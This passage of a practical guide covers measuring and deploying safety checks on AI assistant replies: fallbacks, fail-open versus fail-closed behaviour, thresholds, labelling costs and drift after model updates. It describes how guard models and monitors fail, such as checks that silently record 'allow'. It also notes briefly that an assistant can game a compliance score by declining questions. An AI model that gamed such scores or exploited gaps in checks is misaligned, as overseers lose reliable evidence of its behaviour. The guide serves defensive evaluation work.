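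One user who had been angry about a refusal later decided that ChatGPT had been right to send him to a professional. On average, both groups rated the refusals they were shown close to the middle of a scale from harmful to helpful. Only 13 of the users had experienced a refusal themselves, and most of the examples came from news reports and online complaints, so the study is better evidence of how refusals can go wrong than of how often they do.

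The participants' suggestions are easy to turn into a policy. The assistant could ask what the person means before it refuses. If it does refuse, it could present the limit as its own, not as the user's fault, and offer contacts that the person can use. Some people avoid the US crisis line, 988, because they fear a police visit, so a clinic should offer another contact as well. Some users preferred a plain refusal to a vague change of subject because they could at least tell what had happened.

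### Handing over to staff

Handing a customer over to staff helps only if someone is available to answer. If the invented bank sent all 2,440 flagged replies to staff each day, and each took five minutes, staff would need about 203 hours a day to handle them. Four fifths of that time would go on cases where the AI's original reply was fine. The bank should therefore use approved answers for simple questions and keep staff for cases such as fraud.

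*FinRAG-12B* gives some evidence of how unresolved questions affect customer satisfaction. A large US credit union compared an old model with the new one on 3,297 customer questions. The share left unresolved fell from 20.7% to 13.7%, so staff had to take over fewer. About a quarter of customers with unresolved questions were satisfied, compared with about two thirds of the others. Unresolved questions may also be harder, which could explain part of the gap. Overall satisfaction rose by 3.4 points, but this could be chance.

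The software should send the employee the conversation so that the customer doesn't have to repeat it. It should also send the blocked draft and the rule it broke, with a clear warning on the draft, or a busy employee may paste it into the chat. If no one is available, the customer should be told at once when someone will be and what to do until then.

### Failing open and failing closed

A check can also time out, break or return an answer that the software can't interpret. Failing open releases the reply anyway, and failing closed withholds it. Suppose the invented bank's check fails on a random 1% of replies. Failing open would release about five unchecked violations a day, while failing closed would withhold about 995 good replies. In practice, the failures may not be random. Checks may time out most often on long conversations, where advice tends to build up.

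*PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter that stops programmers from sending confidential data to AI coding tools, fails closed. It blocks the message if the check returns no verdict within 10 seconds or returns an unreadable one. The justification is that a leak is irreversible, while a false alarm "merely inconveniences the developer". That reasoning doesn't carry over to a customer who is on the phone with a fraudster, because a blocked answer could do them serious harm.

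Microsoft's Azure filter fails open. If it is down or too slow, the model's reply arrives unfiltered with the usual success code, and only an error message in another field shows that it wasn't filtered. A bank whose software ignored that field would record these replies as checked.

A firm's checks can also fail open by accident. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 popular open-source AI agents and found places in 30 of them where the program accepted a default after a model gave an invalid answer. In Google's Gemini CLI, a coding tool, an optional safety check asks a model whether an action is allowed. If the answer is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the program records "allow". Two later safeguards would block the action if they received an error, but they never receive one. The agents studied were mostly coding tools and personal assistants,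 and the study excluded plain chatbots, but the same error is easy to make in a bank's software.

The remedy is to record "no verdict" as a separate result from "pass". Before launch, the firm should also make the check time out, return nothing and return garbled text, and see what appears on the customer's screen each time. It should test an empty reply from the assistant too, because a filter that looks only for forbidden words would pass one. In Gringras's test, GPT-5.2 returned no text for 33.2% of the doctors' questions, nearly always because it had used up its token limit.

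An uncertain verdict differs from a failed check because a score near the threshold is still evidence about the reply. The software can get a second opinion or ask the customer a question. Treating every uncertain verdict as a sign of danger can lead to too much blocking, as in the Irvine crisis study, where blocking rose from 6% to 16%.

### Choosing by type of question

A firm can decide in advance what happens when a check fails for each type of question, instead of failing open or closed everywhere. It can base each decision on how much harm a bad reply would do compared with no reply. The bank and clinic here are invented.

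| Question | If the check flags the reply | If the check gives no verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Branch opening hours | Send the stored hours | Send the stored hours |
| Early-withdrawal charge | Insert the charge from the customer's terms | Show the charge from the record, without generated text |
| Monthly cost of a loan | Add the annual rate from the loan calculator | Show the calculator's result and rate |
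| "Should I buy the share fund?" | Generate once more without a recommendation, then use an approved explanation | Send the approved explanation and offer an adviser |
| A payment the customer didn't make | Send an approved acknowledgment and open a case with staff | Do the same |
| A caller wants the customer to move money | Tell him to stop and hang up, and connect him to the fraud team | Do the same |
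| Booking a clinic visit | Generate once more, then show the booking page | Show the booking page |
| Test results | Withhold them, verify the patient's identity and pass her to staff | Do the same |
| Medication dose | Send approved safety information and pass her to a nurse or pharmacist | Do the same, and never release an unchecked dose |
| Chest pain or suicidal thoughts | Show approved emergency instructions and contacts, and bring in a person | Do the same |

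For fraud, chest pain and suicidal thoughts, the software should show the approved instructions as soon as it recognises the subject, before the model finishes its reply. The customer then gets the most urgent help even if the check later blocks the reply or fails. The software will sometimes misread a message, but the customer then usually just sees an unnecessary warning.

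## Measuring errors and setting thresholds

The check's threshold largely determines how many customers get a fallback answer and how many get a bad reply. A lower threshold catches more violations but raises more false alarms. To choose a threshold, the invented bank has to measure both missed violations and false alarms on its own replies, which takes a lot of labelling because violations are rare.

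### Two test sets

The bank needs experts to label a random sample of ordinary replies and a separate collection of hard cases. The random sample shows how often the check goes wrong in normal use. Before launch, the bank can collect this sample from a pilot with staff or a small group of customers. The hard cases show what kinds of mistake the check makes. They should include reworded promises, fraud warnings that quote the fraudster, recommendations that build up over several messages, and pairs of replies that differ in one detail.

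Error rates on hard cases are a poor guide to error rates on ordinary traffic. In *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), a classifier wrongly flagged 85 of 238 legitimate legal and compliance questions, or 36%, apparently because they contained alarming words. If that rate applied to all its traffic, the bank would expect about 35,500 false alarms a day, but few of its customers ask such questions. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) therefore recommends calculating precision from ordinary traffic and reporting it for a range of base rates, since firms rarely know theirs exactly. The bank's original check, with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, has a precision of 10% if the base rate is 0.25% and 31% if it is 1%.

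Curated test data can also make false alarms look rarer than they are. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors of attempts to trick a model, with each threshold set to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. One detector then flagged between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model it worked with. The bank should therefore set its threshold on a sample of ordinary traffic and keep part of that sample aside for the final measurement, because a threshold looks better on the replies used to choose it than on new ones. Recall will be lower than in any of these tests when people try to evade the check.

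Results should list recall and the false-positive rate in separate columns, because a single score can hide large differences between models. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compared several guard models on the same texts. ShieldGemma wrongly flagged 3.8% of acceptable texts and missed 50.2% of bad ones, while WildGuard wrongly flagged 13.1% and missed 10.9%. At the bank, WildGuard's higher false-positive rate could mean thousands of extra false alarms a day.

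The bank should also break the results down by duty, language and customer group. If one violation in ten is in Polish, a check that catches 45% of those and 95% of the rest still has an overall recall of 90%. *Exstill* (2026) compared guard models in six languages. Llama Guard 4 scored 13 to 15 F1 points below the developer's own guard in English and even further below it in the other languages, so a test in English alone would have understated the gap.

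### How many replies to label

*A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* gives a standard formula from medical testing. To estimate recall *r* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, the number of violations needed is:

*n* = 1.96² × *r*(1 − *r*) / *d*²

For a recall of about 90% and a margin of five percentage points, *n* is 138. Because 0.5% of the bank's replies are violations, the bank would have to label about 27,700 random replies to find 138 violations. At two minutes per reply, this would take one expert more than 900 hours. The formula is an approximation, and 138 is somewhat low. *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria*, a guide to evaluating a blood test, gives a sample size of 158 cases for the same recall and margin.

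The false-positive rate is much easier to estimate, because nearly every reply in a random sample is acceptable. The same 27,700 replies would be enough to estimate a rate of 2% to within 0.2 points.

The main difficulty is measuring recall in small groups. If the check catches 27 of 30 Polish violations, its measured recall is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 74% to 97%. A five-point margin requires 138 violations in each group. Five kinds of violation in three languages make 15 groups, which would require 2,070 violations, or about 414,000 randomly sampled replies. The bank should instead aim for that margin only in the few groups that matter most, and supplement the other groups with violations that its experts write or translate. It should report results on these added violations separately, because they may be easier to catch than real ones.

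If a random sample of 3,000 replies contains no violations, the bank can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%. This is because the chance of finding none at a true rate of *p* is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is 0.1%. At 100,000 replies a day, a rate just under that limit would still mean about 100 violations a day. With the original check in place, about 0.05% of released replies are violations, so 50 reach customers every day, yet roughly one such sample in five would contain none.

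### Sampling more cheaply

A random sample consists mostly of replies that are obviously fine. Stratified sampling reduces the waste by sorting replies into groups, labelling a larger share of the suspicious ones, and then weighting each group by its true size. Suppose the bank runs its check on a day's replies and has a second model, set to be oversensitive, score everything the check passed. The results might look like this:

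| Group | Replies | Labelled | Violations found | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the check | 2,440 | 610 | 112 | 448 |
| Passed, but suspicious to the second model | 3,000 | 1,500 | 22 | 44 |
| Passed by both | 94,560 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

The experts labelled a quarter of the first group, so each violation they found there counts as four. They labelled half of the second group, so each violation there counts as two. The estimated recall is therefore 448 / (448 + 44), or 91%, and estimating it took 12,110 labels instead of 27,700.

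The last group still needs a large sample. Even if a sample of 10,000 replies contains no violations, the 94,560 could still contain up to about 28, which would lower recall to 86%. If the sample were only 1,000 replies, also with no violations, there could be up to about 280, and recall could be as low as 58%.

The second model can be wrong without biasing the estimate, because people still label the replies and every reply has a known chance of selection. A poor model only makes the estimate less precise. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tried the method on a keyword filter run on 1.7 million online comments. The filter was right about nearly 95% of comments but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. The best version of stratified sampling needed up to half as many labels as random sampling. Wei and colleagues recommend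 sorting the comments by score into groups of equal size, labelling a small pilot sample in each, and then labelling more in the groups where the pilot results vary most.

A further refinement is to vary each reply's chance of selection within its group according to its score, and to count each violation found as one divided by that chance. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) tested this on 342,035 decisions by a commercial classifier that was wrong 0.44% of the time. The mean squared error of the estimated error rate was 6.3 times smaller than with random sampling when 500 decisions were labelled, and 4.5 times smaller when 2,500 were. The gain depends on the scores being informative, and it was much smaller on some other datasets.

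The bank could also let an LLM judge do the labelling and correct for the judge's mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that, in this reference's terms, is:

true violation rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

If the judge flags 2.44% of replies, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, the true violation rate is 0.0044 / 0.88, or 0.5%. If the bank had measured the false-positive rate as 2.2% instead, the formula would give 0.27%, about half that. Measuring the false-positive rate to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 19,000 expert labels, so the method saves little labelling when violations are rare. It works better for common faults, such as unnecessary disclaimers. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, where the judge flagged an intermediate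 share of answers, about 200 human labels were enough for an interval 10 percentage points wide.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs

A firm can adjust a threshold only if the check gives a usable score. Small classifiers output one directly. For a guard model whose first word is "safe" or "unsafe", the firm can use the probability the model gave to "unsafe", as in *TWGuard* (2026). This works badly for models that reason first, because after the reasoning that probability is almost always close to zero or one. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, 99.8% of the reasoning model's scores were at zero or one. When the threshold was set to flag only 1% of acceptable texts, the model kept about a tenth of its recall.

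Checks with similar F1 scores can therefore perform very differently. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) compared their guard model with others on users' requests. Their model had an F1 of 0.888, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose reasoning model, had 0.885. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of safe requests, their model caught 78.6% of harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. These are the developer's results on its own test, but the DeepSeek figure fits the pattern of scores at the extremes. Ovalle and colleagues advise firms to treat the default threshold of 0.5 as a starting point and choose their own using labelled conversations.

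Suppose the bank estimates that a missed violation costs it and its customers £100 on average, and that a false alarm costs £2 in staff time and inconvenience. It has measured its check at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Missed violations a day | False alarms a day | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 5% | 25 | 4,975 | £12,450 |
| Middle | 90% | 2% | 50 | 1,990 | £8,980 |
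| High | 75% | 0.5% | 125 | 498 | £13,495 |

The middle threshold is cheapest, and the bank doesn't need exact costs to establish this. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one catches 75 more violations but adds about 1,490 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a missed violation costs more than about 20 times as much as a false alarm. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches only 25 more violations and adds 2,985 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if that ratio is above about 119. The middle threshold is therefore the best of the three for any ratio between about 20 and 119.

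If the scores were true probabilities, the bank could skip the table and flag any reply that scored above 2 / (2 + 100), or about 2%. Scores are seldom that reliable. A classifier trained on a set in which half the replies were violations will usually give scores that are far too high when violations make up only 0.5% of traffic.

Costs also differ greatly between subjects such as opening hours and fraud, so the bank should repeat the calculation for each duty rather than rely on averages. For leaks of other customers' data, it may prefer to set a minimum recall first and then choose the threshold that meets it with the fewest false alarms.

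### How false alarms add up

A bank with several duties will usually run several checks, and any of them may stop a good reply. If four checks each wrongly flag 2% of acceptable replies, and their errors are independent, the share that at least one flags is:

1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8%

If four checks each wrongly flag 2% of good replies and their errors are independent, together they flag about 7,700 good replies a day at the bank, against 1,990 for one check. The total would be 2% if all four always flagged the same replies and 8% if no two ever flagged the same reply, so independence is close to the worst case. To keep the total at 2% with independent errors, each check could wrongly flag only about 0.5% of good replies.

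A team that tests each check alone could approve all four without noticing how many good replies they stop together. The bank should run all four on its ordinary sample and count the good replies that any check stops. It should also count the violations that each check catches and the others miss, since a check that catches few of these may not be worth its false alarms.

### Testing whether the check applies the rule

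Even a check with good error rates may be applying a standard other than the rule it was given. A firm can test for this without labelled data by editing the rule and counting the verdicts that change, as Sadhu and colleagues did in *Verdict Without the Rule* (October 2026).

In the researchers' tests, replacing the rule with one from another area changed only 8% to 12% of the general models' verdicts. With no rule at all, the models' accuracy stayed within four points of its original level. The researchers also measured the activation pattern inside the models that best separated compliant cases from the rest. Editing the rule shifted that measure by only 13% to 23% of its usual size.

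The models did respond to the rule when they needed it to reach the correct verdict. Sadhu and colleagues selected the cases in which deleting the rule turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In those cases, swapping the rule changed 73% to 100% of verdicts, depending on the model. The selection partly explains this result, since a model that fails without the right rule will often fail with an irrelevant one. The results also varied with the material. Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict after 8% of edits in the main test but after 32% when the task was to compare a statement with a contract.

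The low figures may partly reflect the standard prompt, which included only the first 300 characters of each rule and so sometimes left out the deciding words. The test also doesn't show whether a changed verdict is correct. Still, asking the models to quote the relevant clause before deciding didn't significantly improve the results, and it lowered one model's accuracy by 2.8 points on cases where verdicts had seemed not to depend on the rule.

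The bank can get a clearer answer by testing the check on replies that only its own policy prohibits. For example, its policy requires any reply that mentions early withdrawal to state the charge. "Yes, you can withdraw early" should fail with that rule in the prompt and pass without it. If the verdict is the same both times, the check isn't applying the rule to that reply.

### Measuring the assistant against a rulebook

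A bank may also want to know how well the assistant follows the policy before any check intervenes. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, published in November, describe a way to build such a test from almost any written policy. It works in four steps:

1. A language model extracts the obligations from the policy. Eleven documents, including FINRA's rules, Regulation Best Interest and Article 50 of the EU AI Act, yielded 1,003.
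2. Three models vote on whether an assistant could keep or break each obligation in a single reply or tool call. Only 489 obligations passed.
3. For each remaining obligation, the system writes four test questions: a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and one that puts pressure on the assistant to break the rule.
4. An LLM judge rates each answer as compliant (0), marginal (0.5) or a violation (1).

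The score is then:

score = 1 − Σ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

Here *v*ᵢ is the average rating for obligation *i*. The weight *w*ᵢ is 5 if the document uses a word such as "must" and 1.5 if it uses a word such as "should".

Only 25% of the obligations in the conduct regulations passed the second step, because most of them bind the firm. For example, Article 50 governs how a provider designs its system. This result supports having people first rewrite duties as statements about replies, as the bank's compliance team did for early withdrawals. An expert who reviewed a small sample agreed with the models on 94% of the obligations they had kept from AI companies' own specifications, but on only 67% of those they had kept from conduct regulations.

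The absolute scores are not very reliable. Changing the judge moved one assistant's score by 0.22, although the ranking of the assistants hardly changed. The extraction step also tends to drop qualifications, so a test may be stricter than the document it is based on. An assistant can raise its score by declining to answer, because the calculation leaves out the questions it declines. The questions are also artificial, so the score can't replace the base rate measured on real traffic. A bank could reasonably use the method to compare two versions of its assistant, but shouldn't quote the score to a regulator as its compliance rate.

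### Watching the check in service

After launch, experts should keep labelling a random sample of released replies. If the check worked as expected, a weekly sample of 3,000 would contain one or two violations on average. A jump to nine would be a clear warning, but a rise from 50 missed violations a day to 75 would not be noticeable in the sample. Experts can detect smaller changes sooner if they also label a larger sample of replies that a second model finds suspicious and weight the results as before.

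The bank can track the share of replies the check flags each day at no extra cost. Chance alone would seldom move the bank's 2,440 daily flags by more than about 100, but the day of the week and paydays will move them further, so the bank should compare similar days. If violations doubled to 1,000 a day, flags would rise to 2,880. But flags wouldn't change if the assistant started making a new kind of mistake that the check couldn't detect. Complaints and staff corrections may reveal such mistakes first. The bank should track all these figures by duty and language, since a problem that affects one small group can be hidden in the total.

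Any change to a model calls for a new test, even if the supplier describes it as minor. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) updated language models while leaving unchanged the probes that read their activations and the probes' thresholds. Each threshold was meant to flag 1% of harmless prompts. In the worst case, replacing a base model with the version trained to follow instructions raised that rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. A more ordinary update, from one release of a chat model to the next, instead made the probe miss more harmful prompts, cutting recall from 74% to 37%.

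In both cases the probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before, so a test of ranking alone would have missed the failure. Choosing a new threshold on stored harmless prompts needed no new labels and restored the false-positive rate in all nine tests in the first group, including the worst case. Measuring recall again still requires labelled violations. These probes checked prompts and depended directly on the model that changed, so a separate guard model may be less affected, but replacing the guard model itself raises the same problem. In *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026), which concerns a model that decides when to offer a user help, the threshold that gave a 2% false-alarm rate varied more than threefold among six models.

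The bank should therefore keep its labelled test sets and rerun them whenever it changes the assistant, the check, a prompt or the documents the assistant searches. If the law changes, the bank must relabel the sets before rerunning them, because some old labels will be wrong. It should also add new replies to the sets, because customers' questions change and developers gradually tune a check to the examples they already have.

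### What to log

Suppose a customer complains in March that the assistant misinformed her about a withdrawal charge in January. By then the bank may have changed its terms, its model and its threshold. To reconstruct what happened, and to meet its record-keeping duties, it needs a log of each reply with:

- the conversation, the model's draft and what the customer finally received
- the account terms and other documents that the assistant and the check had, with their dates
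- each check's verdict (or lack of one), score, threshold and delay
- the versions of the assistant, the check, the prompts and the policy
- any action by staff and any later expert label

The log must include replies that passed, because the bank can't estimate recall from flagged replies alone. It should also contain the exact text each LLM judge received and returned. Rhodes and Singer kept this text for every test answer, so they could have two other judges rescore more than 2,600 stored records without questioning the assistants again. A bank with similar records could test a proposed threshold or a new judge on last month's replies before the change affected any customers.

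Such a log is full of personal data, so the bank has to restrict access and set a date for deletion. It also needs to record who chose each threshold, which costs and test results they relied on, and when they last reviewed it. Without that record, the bank could show a supervisor that a reply scored 0.48 against a threshold of 0.5 but couldn't explain why the threshold was 0.5.
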